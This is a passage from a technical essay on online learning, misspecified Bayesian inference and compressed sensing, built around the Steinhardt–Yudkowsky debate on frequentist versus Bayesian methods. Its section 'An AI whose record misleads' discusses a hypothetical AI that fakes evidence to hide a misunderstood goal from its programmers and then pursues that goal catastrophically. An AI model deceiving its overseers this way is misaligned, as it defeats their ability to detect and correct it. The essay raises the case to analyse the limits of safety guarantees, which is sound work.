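The proof uses an imaginary learner that sees each round's losses before choosing. Its expected total loss exceeds that of any program by at most k/η. A single round changes a program's total loss, multiplied by η, by at most η. Because the bonuses are exponential, this changes the program's chance of selection by a factor of at most e^η. The real learner's expected loss in each round is therefore at most e^η times the imaginary learner's. Over T rounds the gap between the two is at most about ηT, so the total regret is at most about k/η + ηT.

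If the rate is 1/√t in round t, the bound on regret is (k + 2)√T for every program at once. But k is now outside the square root, which makes the bound much larger for long programs. Hutter and Poland reduce it with a hierarchy. They group the programs by complexity, rounded up to a whole number, and run a separate perturbed leader with a suitable rate in each group. A master learner then treats the groups as experts. The 500-bit program is in group 347, and the master's penalty for that group is only ½ + 2 ln 347, or about 12.2. The bound is then roughly proportional to √(kT).

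Later algorithms don't need a hand-tuned learning rate. Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu (2009) designed one, in *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm*, to make online learning practical for very large pools of experts, where it was unclear how to set the rate. *Impossible Tuning Made Possible* (2021) describes another approach, which makes several copies of each expert with different rates and learns which copy to trust.

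Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, use imaginary gamblers instead:

1. Each program has a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the program will beat the learner in the next round.
2. In round t, the gambler stakes a fraction of their money equal to the program's total lead over the learner so far, divided by t. This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule from the rain forecasts, turned into a bet.
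3. The learner trusts each program in proportion to its starting weight times its gambler's stake, ignoring programs with negative stakes. With these shares, the gamblers can't gain money overall, if we count each one's money in proportion to the program's starting weight. A program with weight w therefore has a gambler with at most 1/w.
4. If the program is R points ahead after T rounds, its gambler has at least e^(R²/(2T))/(2√T). Combining this with the previous step gives R ≤ √(2T(k + ln(2√T))).

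These steps do not depend on the number of programs. Orabona and Pál state their results for finite pools, but the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) recommends parameter-free methods for infinite pools, where there is no fixed ln n to use in setting the learning rate.

A refined betting rule removes the term ln(2√T). *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) uses such a rule to study learning from samples, and its constants correspond to an average regret of √((3k + 9)/T).

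| Rounds until the bound on average regret is 0.1 | 10-bit program | 500-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, rate tuned for this program | 350 | 17,300 |
| Perturbed leader, rate 1/√t | 8,000 | 12 million |
| Perturbed leader with hierarchy | 21,000 | 450,000 |
| Gamblers, simple rule | 2,300 | 71,000 |
| Gamblers, refined rule | 3,000 | 105,000 |

For the long program, the gamblers need about four times as many rounds as the tuned method, but they don't have to know which program to tune for. The refined rule has a better formula but larger constants, so the simple rule's bound is smaller here. Steinhardt's claim is therefore right apart from constants.

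Hutter and Poland also compare their bounds with Bayesian ones. If a source with complexity k generates the data, and someone who knows the source would lose L points on average, a Bayesian with the matching prior loses at most L + 2√(Lk) + 2k on average. The main extra term in the perturbed leader's bound is about 1.4 times as large, but that bound holds on every sequence. With L = 10,000 and a 500-bit source, the main extra term is about 3,700 points for the Bayesian and 5,300 for the perturbed leader. Poland and Zeugmann, in *Fundamental Research for Knowledge Federation*, caution that bounds don't show which method predicts better. They expect expert methods to do worse than Bayesian ones where accurate probability estimates are possible and useful.

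### Making the learner computable

No computer can run infinitely many programs in a round, or tell in general whether a program will ever produce its next prediction. Hutter and Poland solve the first problem by letting programs enter one by one. If the learner sees every program's losses, a program with complexity k can enter in round k without weakening the guarantee much. The 500-bit program joins in round 347. The second problem requires a time limit, and the companion paper *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) suggests stopping each program after 2^t steps in round t.

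With both changes, the learner is computable but far from practical. By round 347, the pool could hold up to 2^500 programs, and each could run for 2^347 steps.

Putnam's argument still applies to this learner. On the computable sequence whose next bit is always the one the learner gives lower probability, the learner is wrong at least half the time on average, while a program that prints the sequence is never wrong. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which only covers programs that run within the time limit. The printing program takes longer because it has to simulate the learner, including all the programs in the learner's pool.

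The learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as every program within the limit, so in the long run none of those programs can do better than guessing on this sequence either. Raising the limit would admit the printing program, but the new learner would then fail on another sequence that takes even longer to compute. Without any limit, the learner competes with all programs but is no longer computable.

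In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed logical induction, a related standard for a reasoner with limited computing time. The reasoner sets prices for tickets that pay 1 if a mathematical statement is true, and revises them as it proves more statements. The prices meet the standard if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Unlike the ordinary Dutch book argument, this standard allows prices of 0.5 on a series of hard statements, such as whether large numbers are prime, as long as no efficient trader can reliably tell which are true. The algorithm that meets the standard is computable but extremely slow, and its guarantees mostly concern the long run.

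*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows why ordinary regret can mislead when answers may arrive long after the predictions. In its example, forecasters predict a first fair coin once, a second 10 times, a third 100 times and so on, and see each coin only after making all the predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%. After six coins there have been 111,111 predictions, of which 100,000 concern the sixth coin. If that coin lands heads, the 50% forecaster has a total squared error of 27,778, while someone who always says heads has at most 11,111. If it lands tails, the same is true of someone who always says tails.

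The best forecaster's average regret therefore never goes to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem by comparing forecasters only on widely spaced predictions. Their algorithm converges to optimal predictions on any series of questions where one forecaster's predictions are optimal. They call their bounds on how long this takes "very, very weak."

### When the learner sees only its own results

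Poland and Hutter wanted a universal method for decisions as well as predictions. Like the doctor choosing among treatments, a decision-maker usually sees only the result of the action taken, so the learner has to explore. In round t, it explores with probability t^(−1/4) by following a random program from the current pool. Otherwise, it follows the perturbed leader.

When the learner explores, it divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that program for exploration. If the probability was 0.001 and the loss 0.5, it records an estimate of 500. The programs it didn't choose get an estimate of 0. These estimates are right on average, but they vary widely for programs with tiny weights, so such programs must enter much later than with full information. A program of weight w enters in round w^(−8). A 10-bit program therefore enters in round 2^80, which would take about 38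 million years to reach at a billion rounds per second.

The regret bound has two parts, one proportional to w^(−11) and another that grows slightly faster than kT^(7/8). A sharper analysis reduces T^(7/8) to T^(3/4), but the first part remains. Average regret against each program still goes to zero in the long run.

Poland and Hutter say that the bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small pools. For example, a good strategy that takes 500 bits to write down has a weight of 2^(−500), which they say is indistinguishable from zero in practice. They also doubt that the algorithm would do much better in practice than its bounds suggest. Even after it has identified a good program, it spends 10% of its time exploring at round 10,000 and 3% at round one million. They call the algorithm "too defensive" and think this is acceptable only if most of the experts are already good.

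Part of the delay comes from treating every program as a separate option. When many programs recommend the same treatment, one patient's result is evidence about all of them, which is why the doctor with a billion advisers could learn fairly quickly. But sharing results doesn't work as well when a program has to control a series of actions before anyone can judge it.

### Actions that change the future

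The prisoner's dilemma shows why a program may need such control. Suppose two players each lose 0.3 points if both cooperate and 0.7 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 1. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner that always cooperates loses 0.3 per round, while one that always defects loses 0.7 per round from the second round on.

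An ordinary expert algorithm learns to defect, because defecting gives a smaller loss in any single round whatever the opponent does. It has no regret by this measure, although it loses more than twice as much as it would by cooperating.

Poland and Hutter fix this by letting the chosen program play for longer and longer blocks. A block of B rounds of cooperation has a total loss of 1 + 0.3(B − 1) if it follows a defection, while a block of B rounds of defection has a total loss of 0.7(B − 1) if it follows cooperation. Cooperation therefore has the lower loss once blocks last at least four rounds. In Poland and Hutter's schedule, the length of block t is t^(1/16), rounded down, so it reaches four only after 4.3 billion blocks. Poland and Zeugmann use t^(1/8), which reaches four after about 65,500 blocks.

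The bound for the block version is even weaker. Its first part is proportional to w^(−22), and average regret falls like T^(−1/10), so reducing average regret tenfold takes 10 billion times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter can improve the exponent of T to nearly −1/3, but this makes the first part even larger. The advantage of the block version is that the learner approaches the best possible performance wherever some program can bring the environment into an ideal state within a fixed number of steps, as in the game against tit-for-tat.

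Regret doesn't include the lasting effects of mistakes that the learner can't undo. Poland and Hutter imagine a choice between praying and cursing. Someone who always prays stays in heaven and loses nothing, but a single curse sends them to hell, where they lose the maximum in every round. A learner without prior knowledge can't know this before trying. After the first curse, its measured regret stops growing because the praying expert is now in hell too and loses just as much. Low regret on the actual history therefore doesn't measure how much better the history could have been.

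In a second version, a learner in hell at time t can return to heaven by praying t times in a row. Poland and Hutter's learner still almost surely ends up in hell for good, because it keeps exploring, which interrupts its prayers.

They also simulated the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give in. Their learner eventually prevailed against any opponent that gives in after a fixed number of defections, however large. It lost to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans with a Solomonoff prior, because AIXI learned faster. But AIXI would not learn to defect against an opponent that gives in only after very many defections. Poland and Hutter therefore question whether any balance between exploring and exploiting is best in every environment.

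### An AI whose record misleads

In the discussion of Steinhardt's essay, Yudkowsky raised a similar problem about artificial intelligence. He imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. It has done this so far by making people happy, which makes its record look excellent. Once intelligent enough, it realizes that its programmers have misunderstood its goal, and it fakes evidence to keep them from finding out. When it has the technology, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky doubted that any frequentist guarantee based on past behavior could handle this case. His rough proposal was a Bayesian AI that learns what its programmers value and asks them when its models of their values conflict.

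Steinhardt replied that an online learner could also ask its programmers if it had a "query programmer" action with a small fixed penalty, such as 0.001. The penalty should be low enough that the AI asks whenever it is seriously uncertain, but high enough that it eventually acts on its own. He acknowledged that the method would also need an upper limit on the regret of every other action, but thought Yudkowsky's proposal left just as much to work out. He also argued that an AI with roughly human abilities would cope with changes of context. Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that humans very often handle such changes badly.

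The limit on regret is the difficult part. If a disaster loses a million points, acting without asking is worth it only if the chance of disaster is below one in a billion. Even if the risk were the same every time, it would take about three billion safe actions to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low. In Yudkowsky's scenario the risk changes as soon as the AI becomes capable enough, so no number of earlier successes would show this.

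The Bayesian version has trouble with the same numbers. Under one hypothesis, the programmers want happy people. A second hypothesis fits all the past data equally well, but under it the next action is a disaster. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, its relative weight stays at about one in a million and the expected loss from acting is about 1 point, so the AI asks. If it takes 31 more bits, the expected loss is below 0.001 and the AI acts. Whether the AI asks therefore depends on a difference of 11 bits in program length, which a change of programming language could easily produce.

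Both proposals also assume that the AI is unsure what it should value. An AI already certain that it should maximize smiles would have no reason to ask its programmers questions or to answer theirs honestly.

Steinhardt conceded that without any assumptions "we're completely screwed," because moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. He thought Bayesians tend to overlook this problem because assigning a prior makes it look mostly solved. That criticism seems fair, but his starting weights don't solve the problem either. To avoid irreversible mistakes, any learner, Bayesian or frequentist, needs to know something about which actions are dangerous before it tries them.

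## Fitting a curve when every model is wrong

Solomonoff's pool contains every computable source, but a working statistician chooses a much smaller set of models, and usually none of them is exactly right. Statisticians call such a set misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that misspecification is a more persistent problem than a bad prior. When a model has a fixed number of unknowns, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally don't correct a wrong model.

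The log-loss guarantee for mixtures still holds when every model is wrong, but people often want something else from a model, such as a curve fitted to scattered points. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a simple problem in which the guarantee holds but Bayesian updating produces a bad curve.

### Points that lie exactly on the curve

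In the simplest experiment, a fair coin toss decides the type of each data point. After heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1/20. After tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The true curve is therefore the flat line y = 0, and about half of the points lie exactly on it.

The Bayesian analyst considers polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50, with a prior that gives more than half of its weight to flat lines. Every model assumes that the noise is equally large at every x, which is a standard assumption in regression and the only false one here.

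After 100 points, the average curve under the posterior strays far from zero. As more points arrive, the posterior shifts to polynomials of increasingly high degree. The same method works very well if the analyst deletes the points at (0, 0), so the errors come from those roughly 50 points, even though they lie exactly on the correct curve.

The main experiment has up to 50 explanatory variables, of which only four matter. Half of the points are again noiseless, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The best model has an expected squared error of 0.025. In the longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that the Bayesian error, averaged over the first 100 points, was about three times as large, or roughly 0.075. Always predicting 0 would have given 0.045, so the analyst would have done better by ignoring the data. The posterior also implied smaller errors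 than the analyst made.

Bayes eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, though they haven't proved this. When they made the noise equal everywhere, Bayes did very well and the extra variables did no harm.

Several other standard ways of choosing a model, including common forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with the same data. With one other prior, Bayes worked when half of the points were noiseless but failed when that share was slightly higher. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their design was "evilly chosen," but a weaker version of the effect remains when the easy points have a little noise. Rianne de Heide found the same overfitting in temperatures at Seattle's airport and in air pollution data from London.

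### How a mixture can predict well and fit badly

A mixture can have lower log loss than every model in it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. Each hypothesis has an average log loss of 0.92 per toss. An equal mixture of the two predicts heads with probability 50% and has an average log loss of 0.69.

Something similar happens in the regression. The curves with high posterior weight all pass close to (0, 0), where half of the data lie, but disagree elsewhere. The prediction from their mixture is therefore narrow at x = 0 and wider at other values of x. The true noise is also smaller at x = 0, and no single model in the set can reproduce this pattern.

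As an example, we can compare the best single model with a mixture whose predictions have a quarter of that model's standard deviation at x = 0 and the same standard deviation elsewhere. We assume that the mean squared error between the mixture's curve and the true curve is 0.05 away from x = 0.

| | Best single model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss at the noiseless points | −0.93 | −2.31 |
| Log loss at the other points | 0.07 | 1.07 |
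| Average log loss | −0.43 | −0.62 |
| Average squared error | 0.025 | 0.050 |

Log loss can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1. The mixture gains more at the noiseless points than it loses at the others, so its log loss is lower even though its squared error is twice as large.

For a single model with noise variance s², the two kinds of error are linked by a formula:

average log loss = (average squared error)/(2s²) + ½ ln(2πs²)

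Among single models with the same s², lower log loss therefore means lower squared error. The formula doesn't apply to mixtures. The log-loss guarantee only limits how much higher the mixture's log loss can be than the best model's. It holds easily when the mixture's log loss is lower, and it doesn't limit the squared error of the mixture's curve.

Grünwald and van Ommen call such a lead hypercompression, because low log loss corresponds to a short compressed file. In one run they followed closely, the lead passed 30 after about 90 points. If the data really came from a model drawn from the prior, the mixture would beat that model by K or more with probability at most e^(−K), which for K = 30 is about one in ten trillion. By the analyst's own probabilities, then, the lead is strong evidence that the model or prior is wrong. But updating only moves weight among the models in the set, so it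 can't take this evidence into account.

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) proves that Bayes never recovers in a more artificial problem. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label using an infinite list of classifiers. The best one is wrong 20% of the time. All the others are right on easy examples and guess at random on hard ones. If 70% of examples are hard, these classifiers are wrong 35% of the time. After m examples, about one in 2^(0.7m) of them has made no mistakes by luck. Under a prior that falls slowly down the list, the first such classifier has a prior weight of roughly 2^(−0.7m), a penalty of 0.70 bits per example. The best classifier's mistakes give it a penalty of 0.72 bits per example, so the lucky one has more posterior weight. Different classifiers get lucky as the data grow, but the Bayesian's error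 rate never falls below about 35%. The largest gap this construction can produce between the Bayesian's error rate and the best classifier's is 16 percentage points. The false assumption is again equal noise, since the model treats a classifier's mistakes as equally likely on every example. A frequentist rule that minimizes an upper bound on the error rate does reach 20%.

### Giving the data less weight

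Grünwald and van Ommen's repair raises the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data, to a power η below 1:

new posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

This is exponential weights with log loss and a learning rate η below 1. Statisticians call the result a tempered, fractional or power posterior. For the fair coin with two wrong hypotheses, 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of about a million to one in favor of the 80% hypothesis when η = 1, but only 4 to 1 when η = 0.1.

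The right η depends on how the data arise, so their method, SafeBayes, chooses it from the data:

1. List candidate values of η, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order, and compute the tempered posterior from the points seen so far.
3. Calculate the expected log loss on the next point for someone who draws one model at random from this posterior and predicts with it alone.
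4. Add up these losses and choose the η with the lowest total.

The third step removes the advantage of mixing. With equal weights on the two coin hypotheses, the loss is 0.92 instead of 0.69. An analyst who scored the mixture itself would usually choose an η close to 1, because the mixture's log loss is very low exactly when its curve is bad.

SafeBayes worked well in these experiments. For the polynomials, it chose η ≈ 0.4 and gave a nearly flat curve. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points to reach a given error as it did with a correct model, which is reasonable because half of the points carried little information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

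A Bayesian can describe part of this repair as a change of prior. With a fixed set of variables, the tempered method gives the same curve as ordinary Bayes with the prior variance of the coefficients multiplied by η, which favors smaller coefficients. But when Grünwald and van Ommen used the data to choose that variance in the usual Bayesian way, the results were terrible. As with the minimax estimate of a coin's bias, a suitable prior exists, but Bayesian reasoning about the problem doesn't lead to it.

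Grünwald and van Ommen note in their supplementary material that the η SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the data, even when that order is arbitrary. The existing proofs that SafeBayes finds a good η hold only under restrictive conditions, and relying on it more generally "requires a leap of faith."

### What each side assumes

Steinhardt's comparison of the assumptions behind online learning and Bayes fits this regression well. The frequentist assumption is that some model in the class has an average error of at most E, which is true here for squared error with E = 0.025. The Bayesian assumption that the data came from the prior is false, because no model in the set has noise that varies with x.

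But the comparison is a little unfair to Bayes, because the mixture's log-loss guarantee doesn't need the data to come from the prior either. The regression goes wrong because the guarantee covers only log loss, and the analyst cares about a different loss. A frequentist who controlled only log loss would have the same problem.

Steinhardt also wondered what Bayesian methods assume, since they often work well when the data didn't come from the prior. Grünwald and van Ommen's analysis suggests part of an answer. They call misspecification benign if no mixture of the models comes closer to the truth, in log loss, than the best single model. Hypercompression can't occur in that case. Misspecification is always benign if the set of models contains every mixture of its members. The usual regression models don't form such a set, since a mixture of two bell curves can have two peaks.

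### Checking the model or changing the loss

Many Bayesian statisticians would say that the analyst should have noticed the problem. A plot would show half the points in one place, and a model with two noise levels would fit much better. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Gelman and Shalizi argue that the most successful Bayesian work depends on this kind of checking and revision. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) summarizes Gelman's view as building a Bayesian model, trying hard to refute it, and changing it when it fails.

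This is good advice for the regression, but a poor defense of the claim that updating is the optimal way to learn. Gelman and Shalizi themselves say that checking and revising models fall outside the Bayesian theory of confirmation. A model that the analyst invents after seeing the plot had no prior probability, so Bayes' rule can't give it a posterior probability. Yudkowsky could answer that an ideal reasoner would have included the better model from the start. That answer works for Solomonoff's predictor, but not for anyone who has to choose 51 polynomials.

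SafeBayes can help with this kind of checking. According to the supplementary material, someone who wants to understand the data can conclude from an η far below 1 that the model can't be right as it stands.

Another reply is to update on the loss the analyst cares about. A loss-based posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior, replaces the likelihood with e^(−η × total loss), which is exponential weights over a continuous range of curves. Jewson's review describes a justification that doesn't require a true model. The posterior is the set of weights that minimizes

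(average total loss under the weights) + (relative entropy from the prior)

With log loss this gives Bayes' rule, and other losses give other posteriors. With absolute error, for example, the method fits a curve to the median of y instead of the mean, and the two can be quite different if the noise is skewed.

The user still has to set the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss doesn't change which curve is best, but it makes the posterior narrower, and the formula doesn't determine how narrow it should be. Grünwald and van Ommen also warn that one posterior isn't suited to every purpose. If the best curve for squared error differs from the best one for absolute error, the posterior can't concentrate on both.

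### Whether tempering improves predictions

Tempering may matter less for prediction than the regression suggests. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that in large samples the choice of η within any fixed positive range makes almost no difference to predictions, even with a misspecified model. For example, with a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, the tempered forecast after x heads in n tosses is (ηx + 1)/(ηn + 2), which gets close to x/n as n grows for any fixed positive η.

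| Data | Forecast with η = 1 | Forecast with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.643 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.6996 | 0.6992 |

Both forecasts approach the best-fitting value, 0.7. The proof assumes that the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting model in this way. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the posterior stays spread over many bad curves until the sample is large, and the sample needed grows with the number of variables. The two results are therefore compatible, and the practical question is whether the posterior has concentrated yet.

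*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) reports that SafeBayes chose an η below 1 for every real network tested. A tempered posterior also predicted better in *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference* (2026), but there the ordinary posterior fitted the data too loosely, the opposite of the problem with the swinging polynomials.

Even when tempering hardly changes the predictions, it can correct the stated uncertainty. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean with a flat prior and assumes each measurement has variance 1, when the true variance is 4. The posterior is then half as wide as it should be, and its 95% intervals contain the true mean only about 67% of the time. Tempering with η = 1/4 doubles their width and restores 95% coverage. But Jewson notes that with several unknowns, a single η can't in general correct all the intervals.

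*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical change for people who mainly want good probability forecasts. Ordinary and loss-based posteriors minimize the average loss of the individual models plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The proposed posterior keeps the penalty but replaces the average loss with the loss of the averaged prediction.

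Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the only hypotheses are again 20% and 80%. The ordinary Bayesian posterior concentrates on 80%, which gives an average log loss of 0.78, worse than the 0.69 from always saying 50%. The new posterior settles with about two thirds of its weight on the 80% hypothesis and one third on the other, so its forecast is 60% and its loss is 0.67, the lowest possible. If one of the hypotheses were true, the new posterior would concentrate on it, as the ordinary one does.

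This method rewards mixing, and SafeBayes removes that reward. Which is better depends on whether the user wants accurate probabilities or the best single curve. The new posterior is hard to compute, and there is no simple rule for updating it with one more observation. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026), McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues derive an approximation that works with a much wider range of standard algorithms. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) uses a posterior of this kind to check whether an ordinary Bayesian analysis is adequate.

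### Sets of distributions

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced on LessWrong in 2020, a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, and the reasoner judges each action by its lowest expected value over the set. For example, someone who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60% would pay up to 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, and would sell one for no less than 0.60. Such a hypothesis can be true even if it describes only part of the world. In the regression, the hypothesis "the curve is flat, and the noise may vary in any way" would cover the data. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to programs that learn by trial and error. As is usual with minimax methods, the reasoner turns down bets that are good under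 most of the set, violates Savage's axioms, and still has to decide which distributions belong in the set.

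## Recovering a sparse signal: whether approximating Bayes is enough

In the curve-fitting problem, Bayesian updating went wrong because every model was false. Steinhardt also posed a problem in which the prior and the model are exactly right and the only difficulty is computation. He aimed it at people who admit that exact Bayesian calculation is often impossible but think we can approximate it, as some hope to do with Solomonoff induction.

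Someone picks 100 of a million coordinates at random, draws a value for each from a normal distribution, and sets the rest to zero. Call the result u. They then take 10,000 measurements. Each uses a known vector xₙ, also with a million coordinates, and gives the number

yₙ = u · xₙ = the sum over all coordinates j of uⱼ × xₙⱼ

The task is to find u from the x's and y's, which contain no noise. (Steinhardt's essay swaps x and y in this formula, a mistake he acknowledged in the comments.) Engineers call this kind of problem compressed sensing, and its best-known use is to speed up MRI scans. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt says he knows people who solved it with approximate Bayesian inference, but that this was "no easy task," whereas frequentist methods solve it trivially.

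### Trying every set

Ordinary algebra can't find u, because 10,000 equations in a million unknowns have infinitely many solutions. But once we guess which 100 coordinates are non-zero, we have 10,000 equations in 100 unknowns. If the x's are random and the guess is wrong, these equations almost surely have no solution, so the posterior puts all its weight on the true u. This already happens with 101 measurements, so a Bayesian with unlimited computing power would need about 1% of the data.

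There are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 coordinates from a million. A computer that had tested a billion billion sets per second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10^406 of them.

A common way to approximate a posterior is to move randomly among the possibilities, spending more time on the more probable ones. This doesn't work here without changes, because a set with 99 of the 100 correct coordinates has a posterior probability of zero, just like a completely wrong set. The probabilities therefore don't show when the search is close.

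### Minimizing absolute values

The method Steinhardt had in mind picks the vector whose coordinates have the smallest sum of absolute values among all vectors that fit the measurements. Suppose there are two unknowns and one measurement, u₁ + 2u₂ = 6. The vectors (6, 0), (0, 3) and (1.2, 2.4) all fit, and their absolute values add up to 6, 3 and 3.6. No other solution has a sum below 3, so the method picks (0, 3). Minimizing the sum of squares would pick (1.2, 2.4), which has no zeros.

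A computer can find the minimum by linear programming. It writes each coordinate as the difference of two non-negative numbers, and minimizes the sum of these numbers subject to the 10,000 equations. The problem is large, since the x's alone contain ten billion numbers, but the running time grows only polynomially with its size.

In the small example, the method would be wrong if the true vector were (6, 0). With enough random measurements, such failures become very unlikely:

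1. Any other vector that fits the data has the form u + h, where h is a change that no measurement detects, so h · xₙ = 0 for every n.
2. On the 100 non-zero coordinates of u, the change can lower the sum by at most the total of its own absolute values there. On the other 999,900, where u is zero, it raises the sum by the total of its absolute values there.
3. The sum for u + h can therefore be as low as that for u only if at least half of h, measured by absolute values, lies on those 100 coordinates.

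A typical undetectable change has only about 0.01% of its total there. But with too few measurements, there are so many undetectable changes that some have enough of their total there to do harm. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) and *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) treat this geometrically. The harmful changes form a narrow cone, and the undetectable ones form a random flat space through its tip. The flat space very probably misses the rest of the cone once the number of measurements is somewhat larger than a measure of the cone's width.

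When s of the d coordinates are non-zero, the main term in the number of measurements required is 2s ln(d/s), which here is 2 × 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 1,840. A precise bound quoted in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) adds 5s/4, for a total of about 1,970. Steinhardt's 10,000 measurements are about five times that number.

Yudkowsky had looked the problem up and suspected that it was NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Finding the sparsest solution to arbitrary equations is indeed NP-hard. Steinhardt replied that the problem is easy when the measurements nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector, as random measurements almost always do.

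The guarantee depends on the x's being random, which the experimenter can often control, but u doesn't need to be random. The method never uses the normal distribution of the 100 values, or even their number. A stricter requirement is that a single set of measurements work for every sparse vector at once. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* gives a bound for this, which comes to about 12,500 measurements here.

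Ignoring the prior means the method needs more data. A finer version of the geometric calculation shows that it almost always fails with far fewer than 1,300 measurements, whereas trying every set needs 101. Yudkowsky's comparison of exact Bayes to the Carnot engine fits well here, because the exact calculation shows how little data could suffice.

### The Laplace prior

A commenter called Leon pointed out that many methods of this type have a Bayesian interpretation. The Laplace prior gives each coordinate a density proportional to e^(−λ|uⱼ|), which has a sharp peak at zero. Its negative logarithm, summed over the coordinates, is λ times the sum of absolute values, plus a constant. The vector with the smallest sum therefore has the highest posterior density.

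Steinhardt answered that this point is sparse, but the posterior gives sparse vectors a total probability of zero. For example, take a single coordinate with λ = 1 and a measurement of 0.5 with noise variance 1. The posterior density is highest at exactly 0, but the posterior probability is 63% that the coordinate is positive, 37% that it is negative, and zero that it is exactly 0. Someone who believed this prior would have no reason to report the peak as a summary of their beliefs.

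Leon replied that physical quantities are rarely exactly zero, so a Bayesian might be content with many coordinates near zero, and thought the posterior would provide that. But in a typical draw from the Laplace prior, the 100 largest of a million coordinates make up only about 0.1% of the total absolute value, whereas in u they make up all of it. The prior also matters a lot here, because the measurements leave 990,000 dimensions undetermined. *From Estimation to Sampling for Bayesian Linear Regression with Spike-and-Slab Prior* (2023) makes the general point that a good posterior peak doesn't guarantee a good posterior.

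Leon also suggested that the Laplace prior could stand in for a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which each coordinate is exactly zero with some probability and otherwise comes from a spread-out distribution. The spike-and-slab prior describes Steinhardt's problem much better, but it brings back the enormous number of sets.

### Background theory or toolbox

Yudkowsky said that minimizing absolute values was "pretty much what I would try". He saw no conflict between this and his view of Bayes as a background theory. In his view, probability theory determines how good any proposed vector is, and people may use any method they like to solve the resulting minimization problem. He asked why, without such a theory, one shouldn't choose a hundred random 1s. He did not count algorithms that "find good points on a Bayesian fitness landscape" as evidence against Bayes.

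He is right about the target, because the correct posterior puts all its probability on u. If the linear program returns a vector that fits the data and has only 100 non-zero coordinates, a Bayesian can tell immediately that it is u.

Steinhardt asked why every successful method should need a Bayesian explanation. He originally believed that every such method did, but gradually gave up this view as he found it less productive than other ways of looking at problems. He thought that a tool being useful was no reason to make it a universal standard.

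The sparse signal example supports him on this point. The Bayesian account explains why u is the right answer, but not why minimizing absolute values finds it. The geometric argument explains that, and it uses no prior over u. A frequentist also doesn't need a prior to reject a hundred random 1s, since they wouldn't fit the measurements. The dispute mixes several questions, and Yudkowsky is mainly answering the one about ideal reasoning, while Steinhardt is mainly answering the one about which algorithm to run.

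The commenter Ilya Shpitser offered a harder case for Yudkowsky. Suppose we measure four continuous quantities, A, B, C and D, and want to know whether A is independent of B and C is independent of D, with no other independences. Frequentists have tests for independence that don't assume any particular form for the distributions. Shpitser knew of no one who could write down the likelihood for this hypothesis, which Bayes' rule requires. Another commenter, johnswentworth, outlined a Bayesian calculation for yes-or-no variables and suggested sorting continuous data into bins, but called the full approach "completely unscalable." A Bayesian explanation of why the tests work may still exist in principle, but if nobody can write it down, it can't be how people know that they work.

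### Sampling from the posterior

With noisy measurements, the posterior spreads over many vectors and provides information that the absolute-value method doesn't. Suppose each coordinate has a 0.01% prior probability of being non-zero, the non-zero coordinates come from a standard normal distribution, and we can estimate each coordinate separately with a standard error of 0.1. The probability that a coordinate is non-zero is then 3% if its estimate is 0.40, 47% if it is 0.48, and 97% if it is 0.55. A doctor choosing which genes to investigate might well want these probabilities.

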